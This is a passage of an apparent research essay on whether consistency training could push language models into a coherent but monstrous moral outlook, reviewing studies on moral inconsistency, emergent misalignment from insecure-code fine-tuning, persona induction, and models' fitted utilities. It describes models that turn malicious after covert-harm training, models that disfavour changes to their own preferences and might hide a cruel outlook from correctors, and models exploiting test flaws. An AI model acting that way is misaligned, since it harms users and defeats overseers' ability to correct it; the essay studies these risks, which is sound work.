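The most important assumption is that humane outlooks spread evenly over all the patterns. People's answers to hard moral questions tend to go together. Someone who thinks it is wrong to buy luxuries while others starve may be more likely to think it is wrong to eat meat. Suppose that one humane pattern has 60% of the prior probability, that the other 15 have 2% each, and that the monstrous outlook still has 10%. Suppose also that the popular pattern isn't "yes" to all four hard questions. The popular humane outlook now has a coherence of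 −0.74, far above the monster's −3.32. It also wins on mutual predictability, though only by −0.19 to −0.26. Sharpening now reduces the monstrous outlook's share instead of increasing it:

| β | Monstrous share if humane outlooks spread evenly | Monstrous share if one humane outlook has 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 38% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 86% | 0.00006% |

The monstrous outlook has the same prior probability in both columns, so a developer can't predict the result just from how often a pretrained model produces monstrous answers. She would also need to know how tightly the humane and monstrous answers each cluster.

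The condition that Qiu and colleagues state for their method correctly flags the risk here. When probability is spread evenly across the humane outlooks, each takes 4.15 bits to describe, while the average set drawn from the prior takes 4.07. If one of these outlooks is correct, it narrowly fails the condition. When one humane outlook has 60% of the probability, it takes only 0.74 bits, compared with an average of 2.47, so it easily passes if it is the correct one. But the developer must already know which outlook is correct to apply this test.

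## Experiments on consistency and moral judgment

The numbers in that example were invented, and a developer can't easily get the real ones from a pretrained model. But researchers can search a real model for its most coherent moral answers and compare them with people's judgments. They can also measure how consistent a model's moral answers are before any such search, and test whether its judgments improve when training makes them more consistent.

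### The same dilemma in different words

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether a model contradicts itself even when every question comes from the same school of ethics. In one of their four scenarios, your mother has dementia and wakes up terrified each morning, asking for her husband, who died five years ago. You tell her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three questions framed in terms of duties, three in terms of outcomes and three in terms of character. Three small models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered them. Human annotators and AI agents then translated the answers into logical statements, and the researchers checked each pair of answers within a set of three for contradictions.

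They report contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from a single combination, the dementia scenario with questions about duties. Three answers make three pairs, so the three models produced nine pairs between them, and seven of the nine conflicted. In four of the twelve combinations of scenario and school, no model contradicted itself at all. Adding up all the combinations gives 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%. (The paper prints slightly higher averages for outcomes and character than its own tables imply.)

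Even 18% may be too high. Two questions about the dementia scenario end with "Is this morally correct?" In the first, "this" is lying to your mother, which is described as violating a universal duty to tell the truth. In the second, it is telling her the truth, which is described as putting a rigid rule ahead of your duty to protect her. Llama answered both cautiously, saying first that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and then that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her from harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count these answers as a conflict because one describes what the choice depends on and the other states an obligation, but a person could say both without contradicting herself.

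A different problem with the questions about outcomes is that they supply different facts. In a scenario about library funding, one question includes the fact that rural branches serve people who have no alternative, and another includes the fact that spreading the money evenly would overwhelm the busy branches. A utilitarian should consider such facts, so a change of verdict isn't necessarily a mistake.

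Nokhiz and colleagues argue that a model has to be coherent before anyone can align it with human values. They have a point, since nobody can rely on a model to be kind if its answers change with the wording of the question. But coherence is not enough for alignment, because Caligula's outlook is coherent and still monstrous.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) gives a firmer estimate of how unstable moral verdicts are. It uses 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote each dispute in eleven ways, and four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) were asked who was at fault. These four are much larger than the models Nokhiz and colleagues used, though they have since been replaced by newer versions. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten disputes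 and agreed that the underlying conflict was intact in every one.

Trivial changes, such as different weather or an extra irrelevant sentence, altered the verdict 7.5% of the time. Most of this was probably chance, because the models' verdicts also changed in 4% to 13% of cases when they were given the same text again. Changing the point of view, by retelling the story in the third person or as a plain first-person dilemma without the forum's slang, altered the verdict 24.3% of the time.

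Some of the rewritten versions added a hint about who was to blame. If the narrator mentioned that most people thought she had overreacted, the models blamed her more. If she said that she didn't think she had done anything wrong, the models often judged her more harshly too. A model may be right to consider such remarks, since the narrator's friends may know something about the quarrel that she left out.

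The effect of the prompt's format is harder to defend, because the format has nothing to do with the dispute. In a smaller sample of 1,200 cases, van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only how they asked for the verdict, for example by requesting the explanation first or moving the instructions to another part of the prompt. Across the formats that asked for a fixed set of verdicts, the models' verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time. The sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including "no one at fault", where models were least stable, so agreement might be higher on a typical mix of disputes.

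A model that blamed the narrator in every dispute would have been perfectly stable on all these tests. Researchers need to compare a model's answers with something outside the model to find out whether a coherent set of answers is also a good one.

### Where the coherent answers lay

Alizadeh and colleagues used human judgments for this purpose. They ran ICM's search for mutually predictable labels on four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. They gave each model 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank without the crowd's verdicts, then compared ICM's labels with those verdicts.

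ICM's labels agreed with the crowd on at least 81% of the claims for every model. When the researchers asked the pretrained models directly, the smaller Llama did little better than chance and the larger one reached about 75%. ICM also did better than the chat versions of the models, which had been trained further after pretraining. For three of the four models, training on ICM's labels worked slightly better than training on human labels.

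The results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios that crowdworkers wrote to illustrate different moral theories. On items about everyday morality, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. On utilitarian items, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy rose only from 52% to 60% for the smaller Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but the items suggest another explanation. A utilitarian item asks which of two experiences is more pleasant. In one, someone plays hide and seek with a younger brother, who either giggles every time he is found or gets tired enough to nap without whining. Knowing the answer gives you very little help in predicting the answer for the next pair. But if you know that a person disapproves of feeding expired meat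 to a neighbour's dog, you can guess what she thinks of many other careless acts. ICM relies on such predictions, so it may have had less information to use on the utilitarian items.

The third test applied 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to each of 213 groups of people, such as women, refugees and Norwegians, making 8,094 statements in all. ICM's labels were wrong for 4.1% of them, compared with 9.85% for the chat models and 11.97% for the pretrained models without ICM. ICM helped least with statements about religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

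Some of these errors may not be moral ones. All the models made fewer mistakes when the statements said people "should have" a right than when they said people "have" it. The models are also apparently supposed to reject some statements, such as that people from North Korea are arbitrarily arrested, where accepting the statement might reflect knowledge of the facts rather than approval of the arrests.

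ICM's advantage on this test isn't very surprising either. If a model has seen that women, refugees and Norwegians all have the right to a fair trial, it can easily predict the same answer for Peruvians. A search for predictable labels will therefore tend to treat the groups alike, which helps when a model has picked up prejudices against some of them. But labels that denied every right to every group would be just as uniform, so uniformity can't explain why the models mostly affirmed these rights.

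All three tests measured accuracy as agreement with people, such as the English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain who supplied the verdicts for much of ETHICS. The results therefore show that the coherent answers were close to ordinary moral opinion, but not that coherence made them right.

The finding is still good news for developers. ICM didn't settle on anything close to the reverse of ordinary morality with any of the four models, though its rules against contradictions allowed it to. If it had, it would have agreed with the crowd less than half the time. So on these questions, real pretrained models look more like the version of the invented example in which one humane outlook had most of the probability.

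There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, ETHICS leaves out scenarios on which annotators disagreed, keeping an item only if, for example, four out of five gave the same verdict. This is a sensible way to get a clear answer key, but it excludes hard questions such as whether to eat meat. In the invented example, the monstrous outlook won because humane people disagreed about questions like that. Second, ETHICS appeared in 2021, well before companies trained these models, so the models may have read some of the scenarios together with the verdicts, which would make the human labels easier to predict.

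In a larger experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank examples, trained a model on those labels, and used it to label the rest of a set of about 199,000. They then trained a reward model on the whole set. It matched the crowd's judgments on 71.3% to 75.4% of new examples, which they describe as close to the result from human labels. A chatbot trained with this reward model would learn from judgments that differ from the crowd's about a quarter of the time. They say human oversight remains essential.

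### Steadier verdicts that were no better

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind hoped that training a model to argue well would also improve its moral judgment. They used 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. For each one, a small Gemma model wrote eight answers from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. The same model then compared every pair of answers, in both orders, and chose the one with the better argument. Answers that won more comparisons received more reward.

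The model's verdicts became more consistent with one another, although training did not reward consistency itself. The table compares the model before and after training. The last column shows results for the untrained model with four carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
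| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the accepted moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

On the 680 ambiguous dilemmas in the first row, training more than halved how often the order of the options affected the verdict. None of the other three measures clearly improved. A developer who looked only at the first row would have thought the model had become a better moral judge.

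Training made the model's answers sound more like rulings. It used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "although" less often. In an early answer to a dilemma about state execution, it wrote that a person has dignity because she is a rational agent. By the end of training, it wrote that we must move beyond sentimentality. On everyday requests for advice, the share of replies that hedged or avoided a direct answer fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

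The second row uses posts from people asking for advice about a quarrel. The researchers checked whether the model sided with the narrator whichever person told the story. If a husband says his wife was unreasonable to walk out of dinner, it agrees with him, and if she describes the same dinner, it agrees with her. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues treat this as a failure of validity, since the model follows the user instead of judging the case. It is also a kind of inconsistency, because the two replies are hard to reconcile. So they found, in part, that a model can become more consistent in one way but not in another.

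A developer could therefore try rewarding the model for giving both spouses the same verdict. This might well stop it from siding with whichever spouse is speaking. But the model would get the same reward if it always sided with the crueller spouse.

A model accepts the user's framing when it gives advice without questioning how the user has described the problem. For example, if a man asks how to stop his wife from overreacting, the model accepts his framing if it suggests ways to calm her down without addressing whether she is overreacting. The percentages in this row are unreliable because the model scored its own replies. It marked 5.2% of its replies from before training as accepting the user's framing, while a larger model marked 54.3% of them. Both models' scores showed an increase after training, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

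The three-point drop on fables is small, but it probably isn't an accident of which fables the researchers chose, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 4.8 points. It is less clear that the test measures moral judgment. To choose the accepted moral from five options, a model has to understand what the story recommends but doesn't have to agree with it, just as Caligula could recognize that a fable is about the value of mercy and remain cruel.

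Steadiness didn't carry over from one task to another either. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues asked the trained model to compare human-written arguments, the order of the arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training. The examples in the prompt made the model's verdicts very steady and reduced its siding with the narrator, but also made it much more willing to accept the user's framing. With the examples, it declared 32 of 587 easy dilemmas impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without them.

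The study used one small model and ran each version of the training only once. One variant used machine-written dilemmas instead of dilemmas from novels, and another also trained the model's private reasoning directly. In both variants, verdicts became about as steady as in the main experiment and favored the narrator about four percentage points more often. These results make it less likely that the gap between consistency and validity was an accident of one run.

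The study rewarded good arguments, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer rewarded consistent verdicts directly. But it shows that verdicts can become much more consistent without becoming more valid, at least as these tests measure validity. A low rate of changed verdicts is therefore poor evidence of good moral judgment.

### Training on the model's own plain answers

Irpan and colleagues trained models directly for one kind of consistency, by teaching them to answer an altered prompt the same way they had answered the plain one. After they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist tricks such as wrapping a dangerous request in a story, such tricks succeeded on 2.9% of one set of harmful requests, down from 67.8%. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that merely looked dangerous. In separate tests with multiple-choice questions, models trained this way followed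 users' wrong suggestions less often and did no worse on ordinary questions.

This worked because the plain answers were good. Of the dangerous requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only those the model had refused when it saw them without the story. They warn that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. A developer who filters the prompts this way is judging which answers are right, even if she never writes a label.

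In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied what can happen when the plain answers are bad. They tried seven consistency methods in 602 training runs at the UK AI Security Institute, using models they had deliberately given various faults. One fault was agreeing with users who had made an arithmetic mistake. Consistency training made this less common in only 25% of 174 runs. The version of Irpan and colleagues' method that matches a model's internal activations made it more common by an average of 18.8 percentage points.

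Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues began with models that usually answered plain questions well, whereas the models in the newer study often gave in to the user in the answers they were trained to copy. The effect also depended on earlier training. Among the Llama models, those that had only been pretrained became much more likely to agree with mistaken users, while those already trained to follow instructions hardly changed on average.

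Other faults usually became less common. For instance, models that had learned to exploit flaws in tests did so less often after 63% of the runs. But this fault also declined in about the same share of runs when Africa and Mani trained models on their own answers without selecting for agreement or confidence. So these improvements may not be due to consistency.

The researchers had the correct answers, so they could tell which runs made the models worse at arithmetic. A developer who used the same methods on moral questions would have no such check.

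### What Hare's Nazi would score

None of these studies tests whether a model's outlook is monstrous. Caligula would score perfectly on most of the consistency tests, since he gives the same verdict however you word the question or order the options. Comparing his answers with other people's, as the Norm Bank does, would expose him if he answered candidly, but only because his cruelty affects so many of his answers. A test that reports one average for thousands of answers can easily miss an outlook that is monstrous about a few things and ordinary about the rest.

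The human-rights statements come closest to a test for monstrous outlooks, since they are directly about whether various people are entitled to life, liberty and a fair trial. Suppose a model shares the outlook of Hare's Nazi, who believes that all Jews should die, and answers candidly. It would get all 38 statements about Jews wrong and the rest of the 8,094 statements right. Its error rate would be 0.47%, roughly a ninth of the rate that Alizadeh and colleagues report for ICM.

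They also break the errors down into twelve categories, including religion. The Nazi model would be wrong about 38 of the 456 statements in that category, or 8.3%, still lower than the chat models' average over all statements. A developer would find the problem only by looking at each group separately.

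## Could a trained model settle into a monstrous outlook?

The fact that tests can miss a monstrous outlook matters only if training could produce one. A developer would want to know whether consistency training alone could lead an ordinary pretrained model to such an outlook, whether it could take the model the rest of the way if something else had already pushed it partway, and whether the model would then stay there. The answers may differ, because consistency training might not lead a model to a monstrous outlook by itself but might still keep it there once something else had pushed it towards one.

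### Why an ordinary model might stay decent

In an appendix of likely questions, Qiu and colleagues say their method won't settle on just any coherent falsehood, because the pretrained prior makes most of them improbable. For example, someone who thinks the moon landings were faked has to explain the rocks, the radio signals and the silence of thousands of engineers, and each explanation makes the whole set of answers less probable. Qiu and colleagues expect this protection to grow as models get better at reasoning, because a model that reasons for longer can detect subtler conflicts.

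An experiment by Qiu and colleagues supports the argument. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of related mathematics problems, and also solutions that were wrong but convincing. A very small model gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. But when they measured how much the solutions in a group raised one another's probability, the honest ones scored higher. The researchers suggest that a deceptive solution has to avoid any true statement that would expose it, so it fits badly with solutions to related problems.

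This should help against monstrous outlooks that depend on false beliefs. If a torturer thinks that his victims hardly feel pain, his view conflicts with what a model has read about nerves and burns. But the ideally coherent Caligula has no false beliefs and isn't hiding anything. His outlook conflicts only with the moral judgments in the training text. Those judgments make his answers improbable overall, because far more people condemn torture than defend it. But the same text contains cruel characters, and once a model is continuing the words of one of them, it should predict another cruel answer.

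Qiu and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether what the model has learned is enough to single out one best outlook. They also warn that if what a developer wants differs slightly from what the prior measures, optimizing hard for coherence could have an arbitrarily large effect on the model's alignment. This is more cautious than the "No" in the appendix.

Some practical evidence suggests that ordinary models stay decent. Wen and colleagues used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They had the pretrained model label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, then trained a reward model on those labels. The resulting assistant scored higher on safety than one trained with human labels, though lower on mathematics and coding. If consistency training tended to pull ordinary models towards cruelty, this assistant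 should have scored lower on safety. But Wen and colleagues had put the word "harmless" in the question, so they were searching for the pretrained model's idea of harmlessness rather than for just any coherent outlook.

### Two ways to make a slaveholder consistent

Qiu and colleagues also appeal to the history of slavery. They think the conflict between slavery and universal human rights exposed slavery's moral defence. Some slaveholders did face this conflict. Thomas Jefferson, for example, wrote that all men are created equal but enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime.

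Robert Carter III, a Virginia planter and contemporary of Jefferson, resolved the conflict by freeing hundreds of people, beginning in 1791. George Fitzhugh and Alexander Stephens resolved it by denying equal rights. Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, rejected Jefferson's principle in *Sociology for the South* (1854). He wrote that it would be nearer the truth to say that some men were born with saddles on their backs and others to ride them.

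Stephens was vice president of the Confederacy. In a speech in Savannah in March 1861, he said that Jefferson and most of the leading statesmen of his time had thought slavery wrong in principle, and that they were mistaken because they had assumed the races were equal. The new government, he said, rested on the opposite idea. He granted that black people would have the same rights as white people if the races were equal, so he accepted the reasoning of slavery's opponents and rejected only their premise.

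Stephens was more consistent than Jefferson on this subject, and his view was worse. So the history supports only part of the claim. The idea of equal rights put pressure on people who kept slaves, but it pushed some towards abolition and others towards a more thorough defence of slavery. In the American South, slavery ended because of a war, not because its defenders noticed a contradiction.

Evidence about the premise could help decide which way someone should go. Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery and became one of the most admired speakers in the country, so anyone who heard him had good reason to doubt what Stephens said about black people. Qiu and colleagues say that new observations reveal the incoherence, which fits this example. But consistency training gives a model no new observations and only reorganises what the model has already absorbed.

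A model trained on modern text has learned much that conflicts with Stephens's claims about race, so the prior should count strongly against his outlook. It may count less against that of Fitzhugh, who also thought that poor white workers would be better off with masters. This is partly a factual claim about how they lived, which evidence can undermine. But it is also a judgment that being looked after matters more than being free, and someone who knows all the facts can still make it.

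### Preferences that became more coherent with scale

Models may already have some objectionable preferences before anyone trains them for consistency. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They drew the pairs from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", presented each pair in both orders, and tested how well a single utility function could predict the answers.

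The larger the model, the better a utility function predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes violated transitivity. They also came closer than smaller models to ranking lotteries by expected utility. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

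Some of the preferences were ugly. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* describes a wider gap in those results, roughly 20 to 1 between Nigerian and American lives. GPT-4o may deny valuing one nationality above another if asked directly.

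But the same study found that larger models became strongly opposed, with exceptions, to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. Larger models' preferences also became more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. So growing coherence left these models with mostly ordinary preferences and a few that most people would reject, rather than an outlook like Caligula's.

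The exchange rates are less alarming than they sound because of how the researchers calculated them. They assume that the utility of saving N lives in a country is a × ln N + b, and fit a and b separately for each country. If two countries have the same a, an exchange rate of ten to one means that their values of b differ by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. That is also the difference in utility between saving ten people and saving one in the same country. If a model's preferences depend little on the number of lives saved, a is small, and a very slight preference between countries produces an enormous exchange rate.

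The models also could not rate two outcomes as equally good. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that scores for different countries were more uniform on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and that a four-point scale without the midpoint brought back a hierarchy. Some of the preferences may therefore be tie-breakers. A woman who has to choose between saving a stranger in Leeds and one in York might always choose Leeds without thinking that people in York matter less. Tie-breaking habits can still do harm, for example if a hospital uses a model to decide who gets its last bed.

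It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and again found coherent preferences. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. The researchers then had each model write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

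A model that wanted the high-ranked outcomes should have tried harder to get them. Across 8,400 pairs of entries, judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry with the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, because when the prompt urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful, and the judges preferred those entries to ones written with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time.

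A person with monstrous desires would work hard on a grant proposal that could fulfil them. These models seem to lack that kind of motivation, at least for the outcomes they ranked. But Zhou and Ackerman tested only the quality of writing, and they cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. These results, and the weakness that Ajayi and colleagues found in the same kind of preferences when they tried new choices, suggest that a utility function can fit a model's answers well without describing anything that guides the model in general.

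On this evidence, consistency training probably wouldn't give an ordinary pretrained model a completely monstrous outlook, though it could easily leave a few objectionable preferences in place.

### How a small push can spread

The risk is higher for models that have already been trained to do something harmful. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praise for dictators. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

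In the control experiments, a model trained on secure code showed no such change. Neither did one trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. So the flaws in the code weren't enough to make the model malicious. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the original examples was secretly harming the user it was supposed to help.

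In December 2025, Betley and another group of colleagues trained a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless, and none was enough to identify him. The model nevertheless took on Hitler's persona and became broadly malicious.

An example with invented numbers shows how harmless facts could do this. Suppose the prior gives a one in a million chance that the person answering is Hitler, and that each fact is true of him and of one in five other people. Each fact then multiplies the odds in his favour by five. Nine facts multiply them by about two million, which makes him about twice as likely as everyone else combined. The model can then fill in his political views from what it has read about him. Fine-tuning resembles this calculation only roughly, but the example shows why a villain's low prior probability is weak protection,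 since a few facts can outweigh it.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why models become generally malicious instead of learning only the narrow habit in their training examples. They could train a model to give bad advice on only one subject, but they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The generally malicious version fitted the examples better for the same amount of change to the model, and it withstood small random disturbances better. This is consistent with the idea that training favours short descriptions, since "malicious" is a simpler rule than "malicious about medicine and decent about everything else".

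The spread may be less complete than the word "persona" implies. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained several models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, in twelve combinations. They then asked the trained models 822 questions that ordinary users had put to chatbots and that a model could answer maliciously. They also used the original models' internal activations to measure how far each question lay from the average training example. The further away a question was, the less evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This pattern was almost absent before the harmful training.

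The form of the examples mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, with the same content, misaligned answers became 52.5% less common on average. They also prompted models to act as an evil character and found no link between distance and how evil the answers were. They conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately well with those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.60), but the pattern held in all twelve combinations. Training on a set of facts about one man's life may generalize differently from training on bad advice.

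If Li and colleagues are right, these models are malicious on subjects close to their training examples and more or less ordinary elsewhere, so they don't have a coherent monstrous outlook. Consistency training is supposed to remove this kind of mismatch.

### Which half of the outlook would win?

Consistency training could make such a model decent throughout or malicious throughout. It could become malicious even if most of its answers were decent, because a cruel answer is usually stronger evidence about a character than a decent one. Villains often say ordinary things too, and decent people hardly ever recommend cruelty.

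Suppose a decent character gives a cruel answer to 1% of questions and a villain gives one to half of them. Each cruel answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the villain by 50, while each decent answer roughly halves them, so one cruel answer outweighs five decent ones. Suppose also that the odds against the villain start at a million to one and the model has answered 16 questions. If four answers are cruel, the odds still favour the decent character by almost 600 to 1, and a search for coherent answers would tend to correct those four. If six are cruel, the odds favour the villain by about 17 to 1, and the search would tend to corrupt the ten decent answers, even though they are the majority.

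In an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a minority of answers changed the majority in this way, though in style rather than morals. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 16 questions, 12 scientific and four from people in distress, such as someone who had just lost a job. They then ran Gibbs sampling for 2,048 rounds, redrawing each answer based on the others. The emotional answers changed little, while the scientific ones became more like them. By the end, the model was describing photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

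Qiu and colleagues say they lightly cherry-picked this set-up, and that two others gave similar but less consistent results. A gushing tone is also very different from a moral outlook. But nobody rewarded the model for gushing, and a quarter of the answers were enough to change the rest.

The search can also go wrong in mathematics. In early runs on school problems, Qiu and colleagues found that answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set, which they suspect was highly coherent but often wrong. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original predictions, which its other recent answers did not influence.

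Africa and Mani tested consistency training on models with deliberately planted faults, and their results fit the idea that it can strengthen or weaken a fault. It usually made models more likely to agree with a user's mistaken arithmetic, but it reduced other faults more often than not. These faults were much narrower than a cruel outlook, so the results don't show how strongly a model would have to be pushed towards cruelty before consistency training made it fully cruel. It seems quite likely that training could do this, and a developer has more reason to worry about it than about an ordinary model turning cruel without such a push.

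### Would it last?

If a model reached a coherent monstrous outlook, more consistency training would do little to change that outlook, because changing only one cruel answer would usually lower the score. But a real model gives every answer some probability, so the outlook could still change eventually.

How long a model keeps a monstrous outlook may depend on where each round of training starts. In the fine-tuning version of their method, Qiu and colleagues start every round from the original model. The original prior therefore still has some influence, and in an ordinary model it mostly favours decency. If a developer instead kept training the same model on its own latest answers, each round would make the monstrous outlook more probable at the start of the next. Qiu and colleagues avoid this because it usually makes a model's output degenerate, which might at least make the problem easy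 to notice.

A developer who discovered the problem would presumably try to correct it with good examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly this works. They trained one medium-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. At first the results looked encouraging. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misaligned answers, and further risky advice did not bring them back.

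The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the corrected model misaligned again. They conclude that both misalignment and recovery are very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Their experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that a monstrous outlook would be either easy or especially hard to remove. They also studied the patchy misalignment that Li and colleagues describe, and a fully coherent outlook might be harder to correct because more of its parts support one another.

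A model might also favour keeping its outlook. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with futures in which some of their own preferences had been reversed. The larger the model, the more it disfavoured reversals of its strongest preferences. The researchers stress that this doesn't show current models actively resisting changes to their values. Zhou and Ackerman's results give further reason to doubt that they would, since the models they studied did nothing extra to bring about the outcomes they ranked highest. But a model that did act on its preferences, and preferred to keep them, would have a reason to hide a monstrous outlook from anyone trying to correct it.

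### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies optimised coherence alone and then measured cruelty, egoism or fanaticism. The persona experiment optimised coherence but measured style, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared ICM's moral labels with ordinary opinion and reported mostly averages. A more decisive experiment would begin with several pretrained models that had received no safety training. The researcher would ask each model many moral questions, including many on which decent people disagree, because the worked example with sixteen humane outlooks suggests that a monstrous outlook is most likely to prevail where there is such disagreement. She would then search for coherent answers without using labels and train the models on them.

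She would also run versions in which she had planted some cruel answers at the start, perhaps 1%, 5% or 20% of the total. For comparison, other versions would start with the same number of harmless but eccentric answers, such as that whistling indoors is gravely wrong. A third group of models would train on their own answers without selection for coherence. This group is necessary because, in Africa and Mani's study, one of the faults became less common about as often without selection as with it.

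To measure the results, she would need to score each kind of monstrous outlook separately. She could test for egoism by moving the model itself into and out of the favoured role, and for fanaticism by scoring its treatment of each group of people. Testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests wouldn't be enough. Rao and colleagues ran such a test on their misaligned models and saw no strong effect, because those models mostly gave harmful answers to harmless questions. She would also have to give the models tasks in which they act, since they may not act on their stated preferences.

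If a monstrous outlook appeared in one run in a thousand, she would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A hundred runs without one would show only that the true rate is probably below 3%. Whenever one did appear, she could continue the training, both with and without returning to the original model each round. She could then count how many good examples, matched in length to the bad ones, it took to correct the outlook.

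If the models without planted answers stayed decent and the planted cruelty faded, Qiu and colleagues' argument from the prior would look much stronger. If cruel answers spread from 5% to most of the total while the eccentric ones died out, consistency training would be dangerous in the way its critics fear. If both kinds spread, consistency training would be amplifying any minority of answers that predicted one another well enough, and whether a model ended up monstrous or merely odd would depend on what it had picked up before that training began.

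## What has to be added to coherence

A developer can protect her model without waiting for that experiment. She could give weight to the model's initial judgments, build in a moral premise, supply a few correct answers, or keep the model close to its original version. Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium have faced a similar choice for decades, because critics have complained that the method can make a terrible outlook coherent without making it any better.

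### The man who must sometimes kill at random

Richard Brandt made the best-known version of this complaint in 1979. A person who seeks reflective equilibrium starts from moral judgments she already believes, and Brandt saw no reason to think that believing a judgment firmly makes it credible. If her judgments are prejudices, making them fit together only rearranges them, and the result could be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a coherent fiction.

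Rawls hoped to reduce the problem by starting only from considered judgments, but in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath showed how little this excludes. Their example is a man who judges that people are morally required to kill someone at random now and then. He is calm and well informed, and he gains nothing from the killings. His judgment counts as considered because Rawls's conditions don't restrict a judgment's content, and he can easily find a principle that fits it.

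One remedy is to admit only judgments that the person is justified in holding. This would exclude the random killer's judgment, but people would first have to work out which moral judgments are justified, which is what they wanted the method for. Carl Knight, a political philosopher, doubts that this rule is a good idea. In earlier work, he assumed a weaker rule that excludes only errors of fact and logic. That rule would admit both the killer and Caligula, since neither makes such errors.

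Rawls also suggested discarding judgments that people hold with hesitation, but doing so can make an outlook worse. The encyclopedia describes someone with far-right commitments who still feels a faint attraction to equality and liberty. If he discards his hesitant judgments, he loses the ones most likely to improve his outlook.

Defenders of the method reply that critics focus too much on people's starting judgments and not enough on the reasoning that follows. In the wide version, the killer must consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and most people would give up his judgment long before they finished. But he might be completely certain of it. The encyclopedia compares him to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who could follow the usual procedures and still reach absurd conclusions. T. M. Scanlon adds that we don't have to call the killer justified just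 because he has reached equilibrium. We can look for the point where his reasoning diverged from ours and ask which of us made the better decision there. This seems right, but we would be answering with our own moral judgments, which he doesn't share.

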